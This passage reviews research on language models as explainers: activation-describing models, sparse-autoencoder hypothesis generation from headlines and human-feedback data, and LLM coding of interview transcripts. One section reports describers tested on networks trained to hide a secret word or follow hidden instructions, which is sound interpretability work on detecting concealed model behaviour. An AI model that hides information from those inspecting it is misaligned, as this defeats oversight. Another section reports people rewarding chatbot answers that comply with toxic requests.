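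To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the network, but not the describer, on facts about invented people, such as their home country and favourite food. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted what a person's name might suggest, and 3% of the time when the team shuffled the facts among the people. The describer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the network had learned. When both the people and the answers were made up, so that the right words were new to the describer, both methods scored zero on every question.

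These results resemble two of the faults described at the start. With shuffled facts, the describer answered from its own associations with the names, and with made-up answers, it never proposed the right one. The team also did the reverse, teaching made-up facts to the describer but not to the network. LIT then answered an average of 27% of questions "correctly", and Patchscopes 37%, although the network had learned none of the answers. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. Many of the correct answers in the reversed test may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the describer drew those guesses from a list that only it had learned.

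The made-up facts may also be hard for any method to read from the network's activations. In the experiment where both models had learned the facts, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. If the activations contain little usable information about a person, then a describer failing to report that information doesn't prove that the describer relies on its prior by habit.

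### Facts that aren't in the text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) argue that models that describe activations need broader training. They trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a given set of activations. The last task can use any text, so it provides almost unlimited training examples.

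They then tested the describers on networks trained to conceal information. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the text, so recovering the text would not reveal it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a network. In a second test, where the network followed hidden instructions, the describer scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The describer had not been trained on activations from altered networks like these. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their describers recovered biographical facts that a network had learned in further training, which the describers in the other study mostly failed to do.

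This is good evidence that a describer can learn something from activations that is in neither the text nor its own prior. But any single answer is unreliable, since the describer got the secret word wrong about four times in five. Methods that question the network without looking inside it did at least as well on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

In another experiment, the team ran the same prompt through a network before and after extra training on, for example, risky financial advice. They gave the describer only the difference between the two sets of activations, which removes most of the prompt's influence. The describer could still identify the subject of the extra training from a harmless prompt, about as well as earlier methods.

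Li and colleagues also think verbalization is promising, and they suggest a test that could show whether an answer comes from the network's activations or from the describer's own knowledge. A researcher would choose questions that the network and the describer answer differently, then check whether the describer changes its answer when it receives the activations. Paulo and colleagues test descriptions of single features by changing a feature's strength while the network is writing and measuring whether the new text makes the description easier to predict. This test doesn't depend on the passages where the feature is active. One feature in Gemma 2 had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it, but strengthening it made the network write words about reputation.

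## Selecting a pattern by statistics before a model names it

Sparse autoencoders can also help explain human judgments. Researchers train one on texts that people have judged, then use ordinary statistics to find which of its features are associated with the judgments. A language model describes those features only after they have been selected, so its ideas about why people like things can't affect the selection, though they can affect the descriptions.

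### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same article. The team paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each test and looked for what distinguished the winners. They used about 8,800 pairs for training and 1,000 for tuning, and held back 4,400.

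1. An embedding model turns each headline into a vector of 1,536 numbers.
2. The team trains sparse autoencoders on these vectors, without using the clicks. For headlines they trained two, with 288 features in total.
3. For each pair, they subtract one headline's feature strengths from the other's. A regression predicts the winner from the 288 differences and keeps the 20 most useful features.
4. GPT-4o reads ten headlines on which a chosen feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and names what sets the first ten apart. It does this three times with different samples. GPT-4o mini then applies each name to 200 headlines, and the team keeps the name that best matches the feature's activity.
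5. GPT-4o mini marks which held-out headlines fit each of the 20 names, and a second regression tests which names predict clicks when the others are held constant.

The regression in step 3, called Lasso, chooses a weight β for each feature so as to minimise

prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + ... + |β₂₈₈|)

The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero. The team adjusts λ until exactly 20 non-zero weights remain.

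In step 4, GPT-4o has to explain what makes a neuron fire, and it sees the texts without their click data. It therefore can't rely on a theory of popular headlines, as a proposer can when asked what makes headlines popular.

Fifteen of the 20 names significantly predicted clicks on the held-out headlines. Winning headlines more often mentioned images, awkward situations or someone being surprised. Losing headlines more often included questions to the reader or mentioned environmental issues or good works in a community. Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, differences in clicks come from the headlines. But a headline that mentions surprise also differs from its rival in other ways, so the test doesn't show that surprise caused the clicks.

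### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues ran three other methods on the headlines, on Yelp restaurant reviews (to predict the rating) and on speeches in the US Congress (to predict the speaker's party). Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset.

| Method | How it finds patterns | Significant on headlines | AUC on headlines | Significant on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
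| HypotheSAEs | Autoencoder and regression, then a model names features | 15 of 20 | 0.69 | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | Small network trained on the outcome, then a model names its neurons and refines the names | 5 of 20 | 0.66 | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts, then a model names them | 1 of 20 | 0.62 | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | A model proposes from labelled examples | 3 of 20 | 0.65 | 20 of 60 |

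This comparison is only partly between statistical selection and direct proposal, because NLParam and BERTopic also find a pattern before a model names it. Of the methods compared, only HypoGeniC has a model propose hypotheses directly. It used GPT-4o mini to write them, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write names, so some of the difference between those two methods may come from the models.

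A method also gets a higher count of significant hypotheses when its hypotheses are varied. On Yelp, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted ratings slightly better than those from HypotheSAEs (R² of 0.78 against 0.76), but several of them nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs produced hypotheses about more specific complaints that a restaurant owner could act on, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

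The vocabulary also differs. For headlines, HypoGeniC proposed "evokes curiosity" and a rhetorical question that "may disengage the reader", a description that already includes the predicted effect. ExperiGen, which Sengupta and colleagues built to test its own hypotheses, proposed that "curiosity gap" techniques and "power words" such as "secret" and "breakthrough" attract clicks. These terms come from advice on writing headlines, and though they may describe real patterns, a model could easily have supplied them without any data. "Mentions photography" is less likely to come from such advice, and it's easier to check.

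HypotheSAEs was also faster and cheaper. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11, even though HypoGeniC used less than a fifth of the training data.

### What people chose in seven datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied the same idea to choices between chatbot answers, the kind of data from which ICAI writes its lists of principles. Their method, WIMHF, embeds both answers, subtracts one vector from the other and trains an autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of some property, and a negative value means that B does. GPT-5 names each feature from five pairs with large values. A regression then estimates the feature's effect on people's choices:

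Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Including ℓ keeps a general preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for something else.

The autoencoder never uses the choices, so its features also show what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the data can't show whether people prefer secular answers, even if a proposer makes that hypothesis sound plausible. Annotators for PRISM and for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to include varied values, received the same instruction, but PRISM's answers differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion at all, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations.

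The team studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, and reported prediction scores for five. They compared the features with a reward model, a language model trained to predict people's choices. On average across the five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an older dataset of choices between chatbot answers. The 32 features must leave out some of what decides people's choices in HH-RLHF.

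These are some of the effects on an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
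| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

For refusals, Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values and found that one answer typically refused a toxic request while the other complied, and that users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A model might well not propose this pattern from its prior, since people who write about good chatbot answers seldom say that an answer should comply with harmful requests. When the team ran ICAI on the same data, none of its ten principles mentioned formatting or this preference for compliance.

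To compare tastes across datasets, they had GPT-5 mini apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each. Reddit users preferred jokes and an informal tone, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM preferred answers without them. Anyone who knows Reddit could have guessed what its users preferred. But a proposer that relies on its prior is likely to offer the same theory of what makes a good answer for all of these groups, and that theory would be wrong about at least one of them.

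Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 leading features were significant, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. The paper implies that WIMHF's features were scored by their own numerical values, whereas a model had to apply ICAI's principles to each pair from their wording. If so, the comparison favours WIMHF. With both lists in one regression, ICAI did better on one dataset, by 8 to 4, so the two methods partly find different things.

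### Checks by people, and a test with changed labels

Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. WIMHF doesn't use these notes, so Movva and colleagues had a model compare 5,000 of them with the features. It found that 60.4% of the notes mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence that those differences decided the choice. Active features and notes both describe the same two answers, so they would often match even if the choice had another cause. The model also counted a match when the note and the feature pointed in opposite directions. A harder test would compare active features that predict choices with active features that don't.

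Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 predictive features. By their median ratings, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding the dataset. They judged whether the names were clear and worth pursuing but did not assess whether the names were right.

The relabelling experiment tests the refusal feature more directly. The team took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest values of that feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a small reward model on the swapped pairs. On the safety part of a standard test, where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on the original choices scored 8.9% and the one trained on the swapped choices scored 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as maths, hardly changed. Selecting pairs by the feature had therefore picked out choices that make a trained model less safe. However, the selection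 used the feature's values, not its name, so the swap would have worked equally well if GPT-5 had named the feature poorly.

### How a real pattern gets the wrong name

On the Yelp reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 selected features, using a different sample of reviews each time. One feature's best name, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Its worst name, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%. The regression had correctly selected the feature, but someone who saw only the worst name would have dropped the hypothesis because of wording that didn't quite fit the pattern.

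A fidelity check can catch such an error without using the ratings. The checker marks which texts fit the name, and the team compares those marks with the feature's activity. Precision is the share of texts fitting the name on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of texts with the feature active that fit the name. The F1 score, which combines the two, had a median of 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. Used together, the best names explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst explained 61%.

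The team also proved a limit on how much a name can lose. Let S be the separation score, the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / p

where p is the share of texts without the feature or the share that don't fit the name, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines and has a separation of 0.15. If precision and recall are both 0.90, the loss is at most 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11, so the name must keep a separation of at least 0.04. If both are 0.79, the possible loss is 0.23 and the formula guarantees nothing. Most of the significant headline hypotheses had separations below 0.20, so even a fairly good name needs its own test on held-out data.

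HypotheSAEs includes that test, because its final regression uses the names. WIMHF's main regression uses the features' values, so the 31-point effect belongs to the feature, and it is a separate claim that "refuses user's request" describes that feature. WIMHF drops names that don't correlate significantly with their features. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, however, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a name at that level accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33. It is this low partly because the checker can give only three answers (A, B or neither), while the feature's values are continuous. WIMHF treats the names as a starting point and recommends reading examples from across a feature's whole range.

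Bad names often come from the choice of examples. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, names based on the top tenth of active texts were too narrow. A feature for European leaders might be named "articles about Napoleon". The team instead used the top fifth for the Wikipedia articles and for headlines, and the top half for a collection of bills. They acknowledge that how specific a name should be is a judgement call. The researcher's expectations can influence that judgement too.

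A fidelity check is less useful when the namer and the checker share a misunderstanding, as closely related models like GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, or GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, may do. Earlier, a feature that was active on the word "hand" in "on the other hand" received a high score for a description about body parts. The check relies on the feature's numbers, which the models didn't write, so a name that fits the wrong texts will score badly, but one that fits the right texts for the wrong reason can still pass.

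An accurate name can also mislead. The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects a dislike of irrelevant answers rather than hostility to environmentalism. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found answers that brought up sustainability when the user had asked for formal outfits or help with building a website. The name describes the answers correctly but leaves out the questions, and the autoencoder takes only the answers as input.

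### Patterns the embedding leaves out

The embedding model determines which texts count as similar before any features are learned, so later steps can't recover a property that the embeddings barely record. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The autoencoder then loses further information. On headlines, predictions from all 288 features had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the embeddings, the largest loss at any step for that dataset. Larger autoencoders didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them. On Yelp, most of the loss came from putting features into words, and on the speeches, most came from keeping only 20 features.

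WIMHF repeated its analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and found similar features. It matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run, so every feature got a match even if nothing was close. Some published matches are loose, such as one that pairs withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with answering briefly. Others are close, such as two descriptions of refusing harmful or illegal requests. The main features therefore seem stable, but two embedding models trained on similar text could miss the same features.

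### Comparing like with like

HypotheSAEs found that the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was "I ask unanimous consent", the phrase that ExperiGen traced to the majority party. The name describes the pattern exactly and the prediction holds on new speeches from the same Congress, but the phrase reveals little about political views. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives a similar example from earlier research. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, even though parks aren't a partisan issue.

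Suppose, for example, that party A gives 600 speeches in the west and 400 in the east, while party B gives 400 in the west and 600 in the east. Both parties mention parks in 20% of their western speeches and 2% of their eastern ones. Overall, A mentions parks in 128 of its 1,000 speeches and B in 92 of its 1,000, even though they mention parks at the same rate within each region.

Xu and colleagues let the researcher name such a covariate, here the region, and they change only the selection step of HypotheSAEs. For each speech, they subtract the regional average from both the feature's activity and the party label, then run Lasso on what remains. In the example, the difference over parks disappears. They also give more weight to speeches from small groups, so that common kinds of speech don't hide a pattern in a rare kind. This version assumes that a difference has the same direction in every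 group. A second version lets each feature have a different effect in each group, in case the difference reverses, for instance because a topic moved from one party to the other after 2011.

They tested both on bill summaries with planted differences in topic. A model scored each recovered hypothesis 1 if it was the same as the planted one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was distinct.

| Method | Rare group | Reversed difference |
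|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate effects for each group | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 reads sampled texts | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 reads sampled texts with their groups | 0.06 | 0.22 |

GPT-4.1 also named the features for the statistical methods, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with HypoGeniC. Telling the model which group each text belonged to made almost no difference here and didn't consistently help in further checks with other sample sizes or with the newer GPT-5.4. However, planted topics suit the statistical methods, because embeddings represent topics well.

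The evidence from real data is more limited. Two experts per dataset rated the hypotheses that only one method had found, five per method. Hypotheses that took the covariate into account averaged 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for those from ordinary Lasso. In maths lessons, for example, ordinary Lasso linked how well teachers handle students' errors to the language they use to enforce compliance. With classroom management as a covariate, the adjusted method instead linked it to teachers prompting students to explain concepts to one another.

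The method can't suggest covariates itself, so they have to come from someone who already suspects they matter. For example, a researcher who knew how fast the joke forum had grown could supply the year of posting, and "mentions Trump" might then drop out.

### Testing thousands of concepts

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, extends the same approach to economics, where a typical dataset might be a few hundred people's written answers after an experiment. He uses an existing autoencoder, trained on a language model's activations, to record which of around 10,000 features are active in each answer. He then tests every feature for a difference between the treatment and control groups, and a model names only those that pass.

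So many tests produce many false alarms. If the treatment really affects 100 of 10,000 concepts and each test has a 5% error rate, the researcher should expect 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false discoveries. Even if the researcher also finds all 100 real effects, about 83% of the discoveries will be false. A strict correction that allows almost no false discoveries would miss many real ones, so Carlson controls the chance of making k or more false discoveries, with a small k chosen in advance. To check that k isn't too large, the researcher can randomly assign people to made-up treatment groups and count the discoveries, all of which must be false. This resembles shuffling the votes on jokes, but it tests the statistics and not the names, and a model would find a fluent name for a false discovery too.

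Unlike HypotheSAEs, this method doesn't limit the features to those that best predict the outcome. Carlson argues that such filtering could discard real effects and give researchers another chance to steer the result. He compares researchers who measure only what their theories suggest to someone who looks for lost keys only under the streetlight.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders suit the search for unknown concepts. They accept that autoencoders may do worse than other tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and argue that this explains many of autoencoders' disappointing results. The distinction makes sense for human judgments, because someone who already suspects that surprise attracts clicks can have a model label headlines for surprise without searching through 288 features.

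It's less clear how often the patterns found so far were previously unknown. All 15 of the significant headline hypotheses still predicted clicks after Movva and colleagues controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model. For speeches, 28 of 33 remained predictive after they controlled for 300 phrases from a classic study, so these hypotheses add something to the published lists. But two of the headline findings, surprise and questions to the reader, also appeared among NLParam's results. Neither the headline study nor the one on chatbot answers had a model write hypotheses from the task description alone. Doing this for headlines would show how many of the 15 a model could have guessed without seeing the data.

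## Language models as coders of interview transcripts

Interviews usually lack an outcome, such as votes, clicks or review scores, that researchers can test an explanation against. When parents describe their hopes for a child, a researcher has to decide what their remarks have in common, and the main check on that decision is whether other readers agree. If a language model does the reading, its prior can affect both the categories and which remarks go in them.

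In a study of refugees, models' errors varied with who was speaking, which changed some conclusions. Newer models did about as well as trained coders in a blind comparison on other texts. Even so, models and people often find different themes in the same interviews.

### Two ways to code a transcript

In qualitative research, coding means attaching short labels, or codes, to passages of text. In inductive coding, researchers read the transcripts and create codes that fit them, then often group the codes into broader themes. In deductive coding, they start with a codebook and decide which of its codes apply to each passage. Researchers on a large project may do both, building a codebook from a few transcripts and applying it to the rest.

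In this invented passage, a mother talks about her son's school:

"They always tell you the door's open. But you ring and it's a machine, and you ring again and it's a machine. In the end I stopped being somebody who rings."

| Remark | Code in the speaker's terms | Generic code |
|---|---|---|
| They always tell you the door's open | Being told "the door's open" | School communication |
| You ring and it's a machine | Ringing a machine | Communication barriers |
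| I stopped being somebody who rings | No longer "somebody who rings" | Parental disengagement |

The generic codes aren't exactly wrong, but anyone who knew only that the study was about parents and schools could have written them. "Parental disengagement" also presents something the mother blames on the school as her own failing.

In inductive coding, the model is the proposer, and codes like these can come directly from its prior. *Combining AI and Qualitative Insight for Greater Equity in Health Research* (Bondaronek, 2026) reports that models produced themes with headings such as "challenges", "disruption" and "coping strategies", and sometimes used "well-being", "health" and "quality of life" interchangeably. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), a study of education in Ghana, found that a model's codes were most reliable when they used the speakers' own words.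 The researchers repeatedly had to rewrite the model's neutral wording to restore the professional strain that people had described.

In deductive coding, the model only checks text against a codebook that someone else has written, but its prior still affects what it counts as an instance of a code. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Wenn die KI zu allem Ja sagt* (2026) describes a model sorting research papers by occupational field. It repeatedly classified a paper on how generative AI could help autistic employees as health care, although the abstract didn't mention health care. The researchers suspect that the model associated autism with illness.

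People write generic codes too. In one study of software engineers, an interviewer asked how the company promoted diversity and inclusion, and the engineer replied, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." A person and a language model each coded this reply. One wrote "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". Neither kept the word "invisible", and it's hard to tell which code the model wrote.

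### What Rohingya parents hope for

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested deductive coding on 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. Interviewers had asked Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts what they hoped for their eldest child. The interviews were short, with about 13 questions and answers each, and the team used machine translations into English.

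Sociologists had read some of the transcripts closely and developed a set of codes, and the study used 19 of them. The codes distinguished ambitions, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, from aspirations, such as wanting the child to live with dignity. Other codes recorded what parents could do to help, including whether they had money or information and whether they relied on God. The sociologists then coded 789 of the interviews by hand.

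The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each code, the prompt gave a detailed definition and four worked examples with reasoning. The model then labeled a single question and answer as fitting the code or not.

For comparison, the team used iQual, a method they had helped develop. It trains a small classifier for each code on the interviews the sociologists had coded and doesn't need a large language model. The team held back 200 coded interviews for testing.

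| Method | Average F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85.1% |

Accuracy overstates how well all four methods perform, because most codes are rare and a coder who never used them would usually be right. The F1 score does not count correct omissions of a code. Even iQual's F1 scores were far from perfect, though it beat all three language models on 18 of the 19 codes.

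The language models applied most of the codes too often. In the sociologists' coding, these parents' secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's coding they were about 3 times as common. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models brought "pre-conceptions" from their training data to the task.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Suppose, in an invented example, that 30% of refugees and 20% of hosts express a certain hope. A coder misses some share m of the people who express it, and wrongly applies the code to some share f of the people who don't. The coder will then report

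reported share = true share × (1 − m) + (1 − true share) × f

If m and f are both 10% for everyone, the reported difference shrinks a little but keeps its direction. Now suppose that m stays at 10%, but f is 3% for refugees and 17% for hosts:

| | Refugees | Hosts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Reported, same error rates for both | 34% | 26% | +8 points |
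| Reported, more false alarms for hosts | 29.1% | 31.6% | −2.5 points |

If the two groups are the same size, the coder is right about 90% of the time in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Interviewing more people helps in the first case because it makes the 8-point difference easier to distinguish from chance, but in the second case it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

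To look for errors of the second kind, Ashwin and colleagues tested whether each method's mistakes were related to the speakers' traits, including refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. For iQual, they found a relationship for one of 19 codes, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. For the language models, they found strong evidence of a relationship for many codes. The test is somewhat less likely to detect a relationship for iQual because iQual makes fewer mistakes.

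The errors changed some of the study's findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's coding, the difference was reversed and not significant. ChatGPT's coding also suggested that parents more often had low ambitions when their eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' coding showed no significant difference, and the larger sample coded by iQual gave a marginally significant result in the opposite direction.

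This is good evidence that the models and the sociologists disagreed in ways that depended on the speaker. It's less certain that the models were always the ones at fault. The study treats the sociologists' codes as correct. iQual was trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same sociologists, whereas the language models were given four examples per code. If the sociologists interpreted refugees and hosts differently, iQual would reproduce that difference and still pass the test.

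The prompts' examples of parents who make exceptional efforts include one who saves up for a science summer camp and another who encourages activities that will look good on a college application. Few parents in a refugee camp would talk like this, so some of the preconceptions could have come from the examples rather than from training.

Ashwin and colleagues argue that researchers need some expert coding just to find out whether a language model is biased, and might as well train a small model on that coding. Researchers could also use the expert coding to correct the language model's results statistically. In the peer-reviewed version, which lists the newer Llama 3 among its keywords, Ashwin and colleagues make the same argument a little more cautiously. They had expected the problem to persist as models improved, but all the models they name are far behind those of 2026.

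Comparing different speakers can't fully separate a model's assumptions about a group from real differences in what its members say. Bondaronek's team avoided this problem by giving a model the same text about living through the Covid-19 pandemic and changing only the label for who had written it. Words such as "disillusionment" and "discontent" were more prominent in the analysis when the text was labelled as written by men, and the analysis moved towards "hope" and "healing" when it was labelled as written by women. The difference can't have come from the text, and the team noticed it only by measuring the wording, not by reading the results.

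### Themes that people and models find

Inductive coding gives a model more freedom because there is no codebook to follow. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues had three models look for themes in life-story interviews with 24 hospital patients, about 150,000 words in Polish. Researchers had already found 12 themes in the same interviews.

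| Analysis | Themes | Human themes covered | Length in words | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 12 | | 2,031 | 4.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 5 | 681 | 4.21 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 11 | 7 | 412 | 3.68 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 220 | 2.65 |

A human theme counted as covered only if the model's themes included all of its parts, a strict standard. On a looser measure, GPT-4o's themes overlapped somewhat with the human ones. Each model also found one theme that the researchers had missed but accepted as insightful. Gemini's was the patients' longing to be normal, for example, and Claude's was how they felt distress in their bodies.

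Two outside experts and two of the researchers behind the human analysis gave the ratings. The outside experts had read all the interviews and didn't know that models were involved. The two researchers did know, and the average rating for the human analysis includes the marks they gave their own work. Longer analyses also got higher ratings. The difference in ratings between the human analysis and Gemini's was not statistically significant.

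The team had deliberately given the models the researchers' prior. The prompt described one researcher's background and interpretative biases, and included the team's published review of how people with the disorder experience time. The outside experts later criticised GPT-4o's analysis for relying too heavily on theory and focusing too rigidly on time. The model seems to have given too much weight to the prior in the prompt, though the research questions may also have contributed.

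Automatic measures can miss such differences. Moskalewicz and colleagues used an embedding model to compare the themes' meanings. The average similarity was 0.52 between human and model themes and 0.53 between themes from different models, so by this measure the models were about as close to the researchers as to one another. Yet the models' coverage of the human themes ranged from none to more than half.

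Other comparisons suggest what models tend to leave out. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), people found nine themes, and GPT-4o found six each time, with and without a collection of background material. Three of the human themes appeared on neither of GPT-4o's lists. The human themes focused more on emotional distress and personal circumstances, and GPT-4o's focused more on systems and procedures. Every theme GPT-4o found without the background material matched at least one it found with the material, so its two lists agreed more with each other than with the human list.

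A model can also give a familiar subject more space than the speakers did. In *LLM-TA* (2025), a model analysed interviews with parents of children with a heart condition and proposed the theme "Managing the financial challenges of care". An expert reviewer objected that parents had rarely mentioned money. Anyone might expect such a theme in a study of families with a sick child, so the model's prior seems to have outweighed the transcripts. The reviewer also criticised themes based on rare, dramatic experiences, which must have come from the transcripts but weren't typical of them.

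A model's themes sometimes include the remarks that a person grouped together but not the idea that connects them. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compared how a person and a model grouped remarks from interviews about a robot. The groupings matched far better than they did after the team shuffled the model's labels at random. But the model spread the remarks that the person had grouped as "power dynamics" fairly evenly over three themes, none of which was about power. The number of themes can matter too. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a human analyst divided the codes into more and smaller themes than the model did.

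### Human coders disagree too

Most of these comparisons use the human analysis as the standard, but another team might have found different themes. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), agreement between human coders was only 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may be partly because coders can describe the same idea in different words. The human coders did better than models on difficult sentences but tended to overcomplicate easy ones.

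One solution is to have experts judge the codes without knowing who wrote them. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) did this for the interviews with software engineers. Four experts compared human and model codes for 24 passages and chose the model's codes 61% of the time. However, one expert chose them in 20 of 23 cases, while the other three together chose them in 38 of 72 (53%).

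The experts thought some of the model's codes showed depth, but complained that others broke experiences into too many pieces. They didn't know which codes came from the model, but Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that polish worked in its favor, since its codes were concise and easy to read while the human ones were often longer and less uniform.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, a study led by yet another Liu, ran a larger test of deductive coding. The texts were 2,560 messages from conversations between teachers and an AI system, not interviews, but the task was similar. Three trained people and five models applied a codebook with 72 codes, and a message could have several. The team measured the agreement between two coders by the overlap in their codes:

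J = (number of codes both used) / (number of codes either used)

If one coder chooses "grading" and "feedback" and another chooses "grading" and "lesson planning", they share one code out of three, so J = 0.33. The human coders averaged an overlap of 0.52 with one another and 0.30 with the models. But they had trained together over three rounds, so they may have developed shared habits that the codebook didn't fully convey to the models.

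An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing their source. Of the 515 comparisons between a person and a model that produced a clear winner, the person won 51.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, which is not significantly more than half, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%. The models' low overlap with human coders therefore didn't mean that their coding was worse overall.

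The even result hides large differences between codes. When only one of the two sets included a code, the expert could endorse its use or prefer the set without it:

| Code | Endorsed when a person used it | Endorsed when a model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered scaffolding (support at different levels) | 86% | 27% |
| Generating summative (end-of-unit) assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
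| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |

The models over-applied the first two codes, which often require a reader to infer what a teacher is trying to do. For the last two, the expert thought the human coders were too cautious. The figures for single codes are rough, since half the codes had 18 or fewer such pairs. They also all depend on one expert, and another might share the human coders' caution. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement among people as proof that they are right.

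Agreement among models deserves the same suspicion, because they may share a prior. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) reports agreement above 0.85 between two AI coders on every dataset. But in the teacher study, when all five models applied the same code to a message, human coders also applied it only 63% of the time.

Over-application can be hard to recognise from totals alone. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) had GPT-5.2 look for three subjects in 23 interviews about research data. The model found 43 or 44 mentions of ethics review boards, while the original human coders recorded only 33 in 30 interviews. But the model found the subject in 21 interviews and the human coders found it in 22. The model may have applied the code too freely or counted one long discussion as several mentions.

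### The dispute among qualitative researchers

Some researchers would object to a model's analysis even if it were accurate and blind judges preferred it, because they think a researcher should do the interpreting. In reflexive qualitative research, researchers develop themes through close reading while examining how their own background affects what they notice, so another careful reader might develop different themes. Their prior is part of the method, provided they are open about it. A model can't examine its background in this way, and if it does the interpreting, researchers skip the work that should produce their understanding. Jowsey and colleagues opposed generative AI in reflexive research for reasons like these in a 2025 open letter.

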